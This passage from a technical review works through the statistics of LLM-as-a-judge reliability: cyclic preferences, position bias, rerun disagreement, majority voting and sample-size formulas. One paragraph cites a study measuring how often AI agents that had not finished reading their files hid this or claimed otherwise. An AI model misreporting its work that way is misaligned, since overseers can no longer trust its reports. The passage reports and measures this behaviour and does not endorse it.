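Random error could account for most of the 13 cycles. GPT-OSS-120b, which produced ten of them, changed 14.9% of its verdicts between identical passes with the article last. If its error rate were the same on every pair, it would be about 8%, and two verdicts that agree would both be wrong about 0.8% of the time. Random error would then produce roughly three cycles among the 365 triples that passed in this layout, compared with the four observed.

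A stable cyclic preference should persist through both reruns and swaps, so these results suggest that such preferences are rare, at least for these summaries. But the filter removed most of the triples, probably including many whose summaries were closest in quality. If stable cycles occur mainly in those triples, the filter may have removed them before the count.

### Why a stable average is not a stable cycle

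*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (December 2025) makes the strongest claim for stable inconsistency, using a test it introduced called SAGE. SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. Six models of varying ability wrote the answers in the easy version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six in the hard version.

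SAGE has two measures. Intra-pair instability is the swap disagreement, averaged over all pairs. Weak total order violation is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit one ranking, with ties allowed. Of the 13 judges tested on the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 0.250 and 4.08, and Llama 3.1 8B did worst, scoring 0.573 and 8.87.

The second measure, meant to capture contradictions across the whole set, mostly repeats the first, so it reveals little about cycles. If a verdict changes with the order, at least one of the two verdicts on that pair must change to fit any ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.250 on the first measure therefore accounts for an average of 3.75 of its 4.08 changes per question. Across all 13 judges, disagreement between the orders accounts for 89% to 98% of the changes on the hard version.

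Both measures barely changed between temperatures. Over ten reruns, the standard deviation of intra-pair instability was about 0.0015 for Qwen3-4B and 0.0026 for Qwen3-30B. The study concludes that the measures reflect the judges' underlying reasoning rather than sampling noise.

A stable average rate of inconsistency doesn't show that cycles come from stable preferences, because different pairs can be inconsistent in each run. Even if the inconsistent pairs were chosen at random each time, the average over 9,750 pairs would have a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.005 across runs, depending on the version of the test. The observed standard deviations are lower, which suggests that many of the same pairs were inconsistent in each run. But position bias would also produce this pattern, without any stable cycles.

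Stability across temperatures has the same problem. Suppose that on half of the pairs a judge picks answer A with probability 0.6 in both orders, and on the other half with probability 0.6 when A comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The swap disagreement is 48% on the first half and 52% on the second, which averages 50%. If the judge always gave its more likely verdict at temperature zero, the figures would be 0% and 100%. The average would still be 50%, even though the verdicts would no longer be random.

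The results were similar in the summaries study, which used 50 articles. GPT-5-mini changed 11.2% of its decided verdicts between identical passes when ties were allowed, but its swap disagreement stayed between 57.3% and 58.7%.

The SAGE study attributes the inconsistency to "situational preference", meaning that a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, it had judges write one set of criteria per question and use it for every pair. Intra-pair instability, which is disagreement between the two orders of the same pair, fell by 16.1%, and total order violation fell by 11.0%. These results don't fit the explanation well, because criteria that shift from pair to pair should cause cycles, not disagreement between the two orders. Order disagreement makes up nearly all of total order violation, so a 16.1% drop in the former should lower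 the latter by about 15%. The smaller drop suggests that contradictions between pairs did not become rarer. Fixed criteria may have only made the judges less sensitive to order.

### Repeated choices by seven models

Chawla and colleagues provide the best evidence against simple noise, because they sampled each choice repeatedly. Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. They measured how far the choice probabilities departed from strong stochastic transitivity, and compared the result with simulations in which the probabilities depended only on the gap between two items in an overall ranking. The departures were larger than in the simulations for every model and task, even when the prompt and order were fixed, so variation in prompt or order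 cannot explain them.

This rules out a single quality scale with the same kind of noise on every pair. A model can still have a single ranking, although Chawla and colleagues conclude otherwise. Suppose a model prefers A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with 0.6 and A to C with 0.7. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, because 0.7 is less than 0.9, but the model's usual choices still rank the items A, B, C. Violations of weak stochastic transitivity would be stronger evidence against a single ranking. The paper gives one example, in which GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

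Their own explanation is that the models' choices come from a mixture of several rankings. A statistical model with up to five rankings usually predicted choices on unseen pairs at least as well as one with a single ranking, and the gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. On the factual tasks, the extra rankings seem to represent repeated mistakes about particular items. For example, in a set of 50 cities, DeepSeek-R1 14B's main ranking put Denver 41st, but two others put it third. Of the triples that included Denver, 13.8% violated strong stochastic transitivity, compared with 5.7% of all triples.

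Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot distinguish a mixture from noise correlated between comparisons. They also did not test the explanation that a model weighs several criteria. None of the four tasks involved grading answers, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to judges.

### An experiment that could decide

To settle the question for a particular judge, an evaluator could choose triples of answers that are close in quality and run every pair many times in both orders. The evaluator would use half of the runs to find triples whose majority verdicts form a cycle, and the other half to check whether those triples are still cyclic, since some will look cyclic by chance.

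If the cycles come from random errors around a single ranking, and errors are least likely between the items ranked furthest apart, at most a quarter of the selected triples should be cyclic when judged again. If nearly all of them are, this kind of noise doesn't explain the cycles. A mixture of rankings still could, because if the judge prefers one item in two-thirds of runs, averaging many runs will consistently favor that item.

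The probabilities of the individual verdicts can rule out a mixture of rankings. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three verdicts in a cycle, so under any mixture of rankings the probabilities of those verdicts add up to at most 2. An equal mixture of ABC, BCA and CAB reaches this limit, giving each verdict a probability of two-thirds. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A with probability 0.9 each, the sum is 2.7, and a stable cyclic preference is the only plausible explanation.

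The summaries study already has some suitable data. Its three identical passes with the article last cover 200 triples in both orders for each of the four judges. However, the paper reports only how often verdicts on pairs changed, not whether the same triples were cyclic each time.

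## How many verdicts a reliable estimate needs

The number of times to run a judge depends on what the runs are for. Haldar and Hockenmaier settled on three runs, which were enough to measure a judge's average consistency over hundreds of items. Ayyagari asks for at least five for any published leaderboard entry, as a compromise between cost and precision when reporting how much a leaderboard varies. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs to match the judge's usual verdict 95% of the time, averaged over Yagubyan's questions.

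*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) also arrives at about three, but it averages scores over different orderings of the score options. Three orderings gave most of the possible gain in correlation with human scores.

### Average noise over many items

An evaluator who wants a judge's average noise needs many items but only two runs on each. The two verdicts on an item either agree or differ, and the share of items on which they differ, d, is an unbiased estimate of the average rerun disagreement. If the items are independent, its standard error is

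√(d(1 − d)/n),

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. At d = 0.10, a margin of ±5 points takes about 140 items, and ±2 points takes about 860. Judges with little noise need more items for the same relative precision. Estimating a small d to within half its value takes roughly 15/d items. That is about 300 items at 5%, but about 12,000 at the 0.13% that Ayyagari measured for Claude Haiku 4.5.

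For scores, the evaluator can estimate the standard deviation of the noise instead. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large for all answers, R runs on each of n answers give an estimate with a relative standard error of about 1/√(2n(R − 1)). That error is about 10% with two runs on each of 50 answers, and about 24% with ten runs on a single answer.

The formula for d breaks down when items are few or disagreements are rare. If two runs agree on all 50 items, it gives a margin of zero. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested such methods in simulations with 15 to 100 items. For yes/no data, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 82.6% of the time on average, and 16.6% in the worst case. The bootstrap, which resamples the data, did no better, with an average of 82.5%. The Wilson interval averaged 95.3% and never fell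 below 90.8%. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(d + z²/2n ± z√(d(1 − d)/n + z²/4n²))/(1 + z²/n).

For three disagreements in 50 items, the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.6% to 12.6% for the disagreement rate, and Wilson's gives 2.1% to 16.2%. With no disagreements in 50 items, Wilson's upper limit is 7.1%.

Two runs per item produce this kind of yes/no data. With more runs, the share of differing pairs on an item can fall between 0 and 1, and Arawjo recommends a t-interval calculated on the log-odds scale for such data. Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, selects the method automatically and does not report statistics on fewer than 15 items. It also calculates intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves validating those to future work.

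### Items that share a source

The 5,000 Arena-Hard comparisons in Ayyagari's study come from only 500 prompts, with ten models' answers to each. If a prompt is hard to judge, the judge may give inconsistent verdicts on several of its ten comparisons, so the 5,000 provide less information than 5,000 independent ones would. If m items share each source, such as a prompt, and results from the same source have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times as large as the simple formula implies. For m = 10 and r = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 5,000 comparisons give about the same precision as 2,600 independent ones.

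Clustered standard errors allow for this without an estimate of r. The evaluator subtracts d from each item's result (1 for a disagreement, 0 otherwise), adds up the differences within each source, squares each total and adds up the squares. Taking the square root of that sum and then dividing by n gives the standard error. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that Miller recommended this method for evaluations of language models. The method needs a reasonable number of sources, because a thousand items from five documents provide only five independent totals.

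### More items or more runs

Suppose an evaluator can make 1,000 calls and the true rerun disagreement is 10%. Two runs on each of 500 items give a margin of ±2.6 points. Ten runs on each of 100 items give ±2.5 points if every item is equally noisy, but ±4.0 if a fifth of the items get either verdict with equal probability and the rest never change. Real judges are closer to the second case, since a minority of items produces most of the flips. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Arena-Hard, ten runs per item would take about twice as many calls as two runs per item to reach the same precision, assuming that the items whose verdicts vary are evenly spread between near-certain and a 50/50 split.

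Three runs per item are a safe choice. When there are only two possible verdicts, three runs are always slightly more efficient per call than two runs, no matter how the noise is spread across the items.

New items help even more when the goal is a win rate or an average score. If σ_b² is the variance between items and σ_w² is the variance between runs, the variance of the average is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/R)/n.

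For a fixed number of calls, n × R, the standard error is smallest with one run per item. With Gemini's noise and a win rate near 50%, the variance between items, σ_b², is about 0.225, and the variance between runs on the same item, σ_w², is about 0.025. One run on each of 500 items gives a standard error of 2.24 points. Ten runs on each of the same items lower it only to 2.13, while one run on each of 1,000 items lowers it to 1.58. Messing found a similar result on MMLU exam questions, without a judge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so it was best to use every available question before varying the prompt.

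Extra runs per item are worthwhile when new items are expensive. If a new item costs c times as much as a judge call, the best number of runs per item is about √(c × σ_w²/σ_b²). At c = 10, the formula gives one run for Gemini and about three for a judge whose run noise is as large as the variation between items. Extra runs are also the only option if the evaluator cares about one fixed set of items, because the variation between items (σ_b²) then no longer counts as error. Neither more items nor more runs reduce the error from relying on one judge, so comparing systems across judges is a separate problem.

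### Effects of order and wording

An evaluator who subtracts rerun disagreement from swap disagreement also needs many items. With two runs in each order, no order effect and 10% rerun disagreement, they need between 70 and 360 items to estimate the difference to within ±2 points, depending on how the noise is spread. A real order effect adds some variance.

With several wordings of a prompt, too few runs can make noise look like sensitivity to the wording, because verdict frequencies differ between wordings by chance even if the wording has no effect. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this inflates a naive estimate of the variance between wordings. With K wordings and R runs in each order, chance adds (K − 1)/(2KR) times the rerun disagreement to the estimate.

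In one comparison, with six wordings and four runs, the naive estimate was 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3. The correction lowered these to 0.005 and 0.018, reversing the ranking. The size of the corrections implies that Qwen's reruns disagreed about 19% of the time and Gemma's about 1.5%. Qwen had seemed more sensitive to wording mainly because its verdicts were noisier.

Two runs per wording and order are enough to remove this inflation on average, but detecting a small effect takes many more calls. Feng and colleagues' bounds guarantee a 95% chance of detecting an effect with 40 items, 48 wordings per item and four runs in each order (15,360 calls) if p typically varies between wordings by about 0.11. The same design may well detect smaller effects, but without that guarantee.

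An evaluator who wants to generalise to other wordings also needs a large enough sample of wordings. If the effects are normally distributed, a variance component estimated from k conditions has a relative standard error of at least about √(2/(k − 1)). This minimum is 100% with three wordings, 50% with nine and 20% with 51, regardless of how many items or runs the evaluator adds.

### What repeated verdicts reveal about one item

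A few runs give little information about a single item. If a judge gives the same verdict N times, the 95% upper limit on the probability of any other verdict is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is 45% for five runs. A fair coin gives five identical results 6% of the time. Ayyagari also uses the 45% figure to show that five runs measure individual items poorly, but calls it a Wilson interval, whose upper limit would be 43%. Getting the limit below 10% takes 29 identical verdicts, and getting it below 5% takes 59.

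Repeated verdicts on many items can measure a judge's average noise well, even when there are too few per item to measure the noise on any single one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 774 cases in which an AI agent had not finished reading the files it was given. The judge decided whether the agent had admitted this, left it out or claimed otherwise. Over eight runs, 91.1% of cases had unanimous verdicts and the average flip rate was 2.3%, with a margin of about ±0.6 points. But eight identical verdicts on a single case are, by themselves, consistent with up to a 31% chance that the judge would give a different verdict on another run.

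Combining the two kinds of information gives a more realistic answer. Suppose the judge's verdict is a coin toss on a fifth of the items and never changes on the rest. After five identical verdicts on an item, the probability that it is one of the coin-toss items drops from 20% to 1.5%. The limit of 45% applies when the evaluator knows nothing about the judge's verdicts on other items.

### How many votes settle a verdict

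Evaluators often want to know which verdict a judge usually gives, not how often it departs from it. A majority vote estimates this, and the number of runs it needs depends on how close the judge is to undecided. If the usual verdict has probability p, a majority vote matches it 95% of the time after about

2.7 × p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

runs. The table gives exact probabilities for the three recommended numbers of runs, with two possible verdicts.

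| p | 3 runs | 5 runs | 11 runs | Runs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97% | 99% | almost 100% | 3 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 94% | 99% | 7 |
| 0.7 | 78% | 84% | 92% | 15 |
| 0.6 | 65% | 68% | 75% | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 57% | 59% | 63% | about 270 |

The number of runs needed grows without limit as p approaches 0.5, so no fixed number is enough for every item. At p = 0.55, though, the judge's verdicts are split almost evenly, and it makes more sense to record the item as undecided than to pay for 270 calls.

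Yagubyan drew K runs at random from the 50 on each question and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. A single run matched 86.6% of the time, about what the mean flip rate of 13.6% implies. It took about three runs to reach 90% and 11 to reach 95%.

These averages combine very different questions. The 14 questions with flip rates below 10% needed only three runs for 95%. The other 15 needed 15 runs for 90%, and even 50 runs did not reach 95%. Yagubyan's abstract gives 11 runs for 95% "on average, rising to 15 for high-variance questions", but 15 runs reached only 90% on those questions. The reference verdict is also uncertain on close questions. If the judge gives its usual verdict with probability p = 0.55, the majority of 50 runs matches that verdict only about three-quarters of the time.

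The curve comes from runs at temperature 1 in which the order of the answers varied, so it includes order effects. Yagubyan uses it to recommend at least ten runs at temperature zero, but fewer may be enough at that setting. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate at temperature zero was 2.8%, so a single run matched the majority about 97% of the time. A single run of GPT-4.1-mini matched the majority 92% of the time.

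An evaluator can save runs by stopping early. In a vote over 11 runs, the result is fixed once one verdict has six votes, so a stable item needs only six runs. Yagubyan suggests screening items with five to ten runs each and using 20 to 50 for each ambiguous one.

*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) automates this idea for scores. Each new call goes to the item with the largest σ²/n, its estimated variance divided by the number of calls it has received so far. But the program has to estimate σ² from those same few calls. A judge with p = 0.9 gives three identical verdicts 73% of the time, which makes the raw variance estimate zero. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026), which also allocates calls by variance, warns that repeated calls at temperature zero may be nearly identical and reveal little about the variance.

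### Voting does not remove bias

More votes make the result more likely to match the judge's usual verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) shows this for GPT-OSS-120B, which checked whether coding agents' work met specific criteria. On the 19.8% of criteria where the judge was usually wrong, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and 0.0% with nine. The nine-vote figure had to be zero because the study used the same nine runs to select these criteria. But the binomial formula predicts a decline whenever the judge is right less than half the time.

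Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, uses two runs per item and gold labels to work out how much voting can help. Under Liu's condition for two possible verdicts, three votes are certain to beat one only if the rerun disagreement rate exceeds the judge's error rate. A judge that is wrong on 20% of items but changes only 5% of its verdicts on a rerun fails this condition, and by Liu's formulas its accuracy with three votes could be anywhere from 78.1% to 82.3%. Yang and colleagues, whose juries gained little from repeated votes, likewise conclude that majority voting is "not a generic reliability amplifier".

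Dividing the votes equally between the two answer orders cancels some position bias, but it requires an even number of runs and therefore a rule for ties. When Feng and colleagues changed only the tie rule, their estimate of how a lower temperature affected Qwen's accuracy shifted by 9.84 percentage points.

Correcting the remaining bias takes gold labels, and extra verdicts from the judge can only partly replace them. Arawjo uses prediction-powered inference, which estimates the judge's bias on a random labelled sample and removes it from the full results. If N_lab of N items have labels and r² is the squared correlation between the judge's scores and people's, the labels are worth about

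N_lab/(1 − r²(1 − N_lab/N))

labels without a judge. With 50 labels, 1,000 judged items and r² = 0.4, this is 81. Unlimited judged items would raise it only to 83. Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per condition and sets a minimum of 15.

One of Arawjo's examples uses synthetic data to compare feedback written under two prompts, scored by a judge that favoured longer text. The better prompt produced shorter feedback, and the judge's scores on 60 items showed almost no difference between the prompts (−0.08 points out of 25). With 15 labels per prompt, the corrected estimate favoured the better prompt by 1.43 points, with an interval of 0.53 to 2.32. The true difference was 1.5 points.

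### Precision of kappa

Correcting for chance magnifies sampling error. With observed agreement p_o and expected agreement p_e, the standard error of Cohen's κ is approximately

√(p_o(1 − p_o)/n)/(1 − p_e).

With 100 items and 90% agreement, the numerator is 0.03. For balanced labels, 1 − p_e is 0.5, so κ is 0.80 ± 0.12. If 90% of the labels are A, 1 − p_e is 0.18, so κ is 0.44 ± 0.33. A margin of ±0.1 requires about 140 items with balanced labels and about 1,070 when 90% are A. The formula treats p_e as known, so its margins are too narrow when one label is very rare.

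Three runs were enough for Haldar and Hockenmaier for the same reason. The precision of Krippendorff's α depends mostly on the number of items, and their MT-Bench set contained 761 comparisons. With that many, even two runs would measure the judges' rerun disagreement to within a few points.

### Precision of cycle counts

Comparing every pair of n answers once takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts, or 435 for 30 answers and 4,950 for 100. The number of triples grows faster with n. Thirty answers form 4,060 triples, but these are not independent, since a single wrong verdict can make up to 28 of them cyclic.

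If a judge errs independently with probability e on every pair of n answers, the standard error of the cyclic share is approximately √(3e(1 − e)) × (1 − 2e)/n when n is large and e is not close to one half. With e = 0.1, 9% of triples should be cyclic, and a full calculation gives a margin of ±9.5 percentage points with 10 answers, ±2.9 with 30 and ±0.8 with 100. Treating the triples as independent would understate the margin with 30 answers as ±0.9. The full calculation covers random noise on a fixed set of answers, but not the error from sampling the answers.

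An evaluator could instead use separate triples of answers, each from a different question. A margin of ±3 points would take about 350 triples, or 1,050 verdicts, which is more than twice as many verdicts as 30 answers to one question would need, but the result would describe the judge's behaviour on many questions.

Testing whether cycles recur takes fewer triples, but the cyclic ones have to be found first. Suppose simple noise makes at most a quarter of them recur. Then the chance that 13 or more of 30 independent cyclic triples recur is at most about 2%. If half of all such cycles really recur, a test using 13 as the threshold would detect it about 82% of the time. If 5% of triples are cyclic, finding 30 cyclic ones takes about 600 triples.

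### Sample sizes for item response models

Item response models have no equally simple rule, because they estimate several parameters per judge along with the quality of every answer. Ahn's model gave small gains with only 50 answers, while Ba and colleagues' model gave no clear gains with 200 or 419 items. The two studies had different aims, so these figures offer some guidance but don't set a general minimum.

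Rarely used scores limit how small the sample can be. If a judge gives the lowest score to 2% of answers, a sample of 50 answers contains about one such score, which is too few to locate the lowest threshold. A sample of 500 would contain about ten. Running the judge again on the same answers doesn't solve this, because it adds no new answers.

### Approximate numbers by question

The table assumes independent items, two possible verdicts and, except where it gives another value, 10% rerun disagreement. Margins are at the 95% level.

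| Question | Statistic | Design | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| How noisy is the judge on average? | Rerun disagreement | Two or three runs per item | 140 items for ±5 points, 860 for ±2 |
| Does answer order matter? | Swap minus rerun disagreement | Two runs in each order | 70 to 360 items for ±2 points |
| How much does wording matter in general? | Variance component for wording | Several wordings, at least two runs of each | Nine wordings for a relative standard error of 50% |
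| Is the verdict on one item stable? | Upper limit on the minority probability | Repeated runs on that item | 29 identical verdicts for a limit of 10% |
| What is the usual verdict on one item? | Majority vote, right 95% of the time | Repeated runs on that item | 3 runs at p = 0.9, 15 at 0.7, 270 at 0.55 |
| Do reruns agree beyond chance? | Cohen's κ | Two runs per item | 140 items for ±0.1 with balanced labels, 1,070 with 90/10 labels |
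| How often do verdicts contradict one another? | Cyclic share of triples, about 9% | Every pair of answers once | 30 answers (435 verdicts) for ±3 points |
| Do cycles recur? | Share of cyclic triples that are cyclic again | New runs on each triple, in both orders | 30 cyclic triples to tell a quarter from a half |
| How do judges differ in severity and discrimination? | Item response parameters | Several judges score the same answers | No general rule; 50 answers gave small gains in one study |
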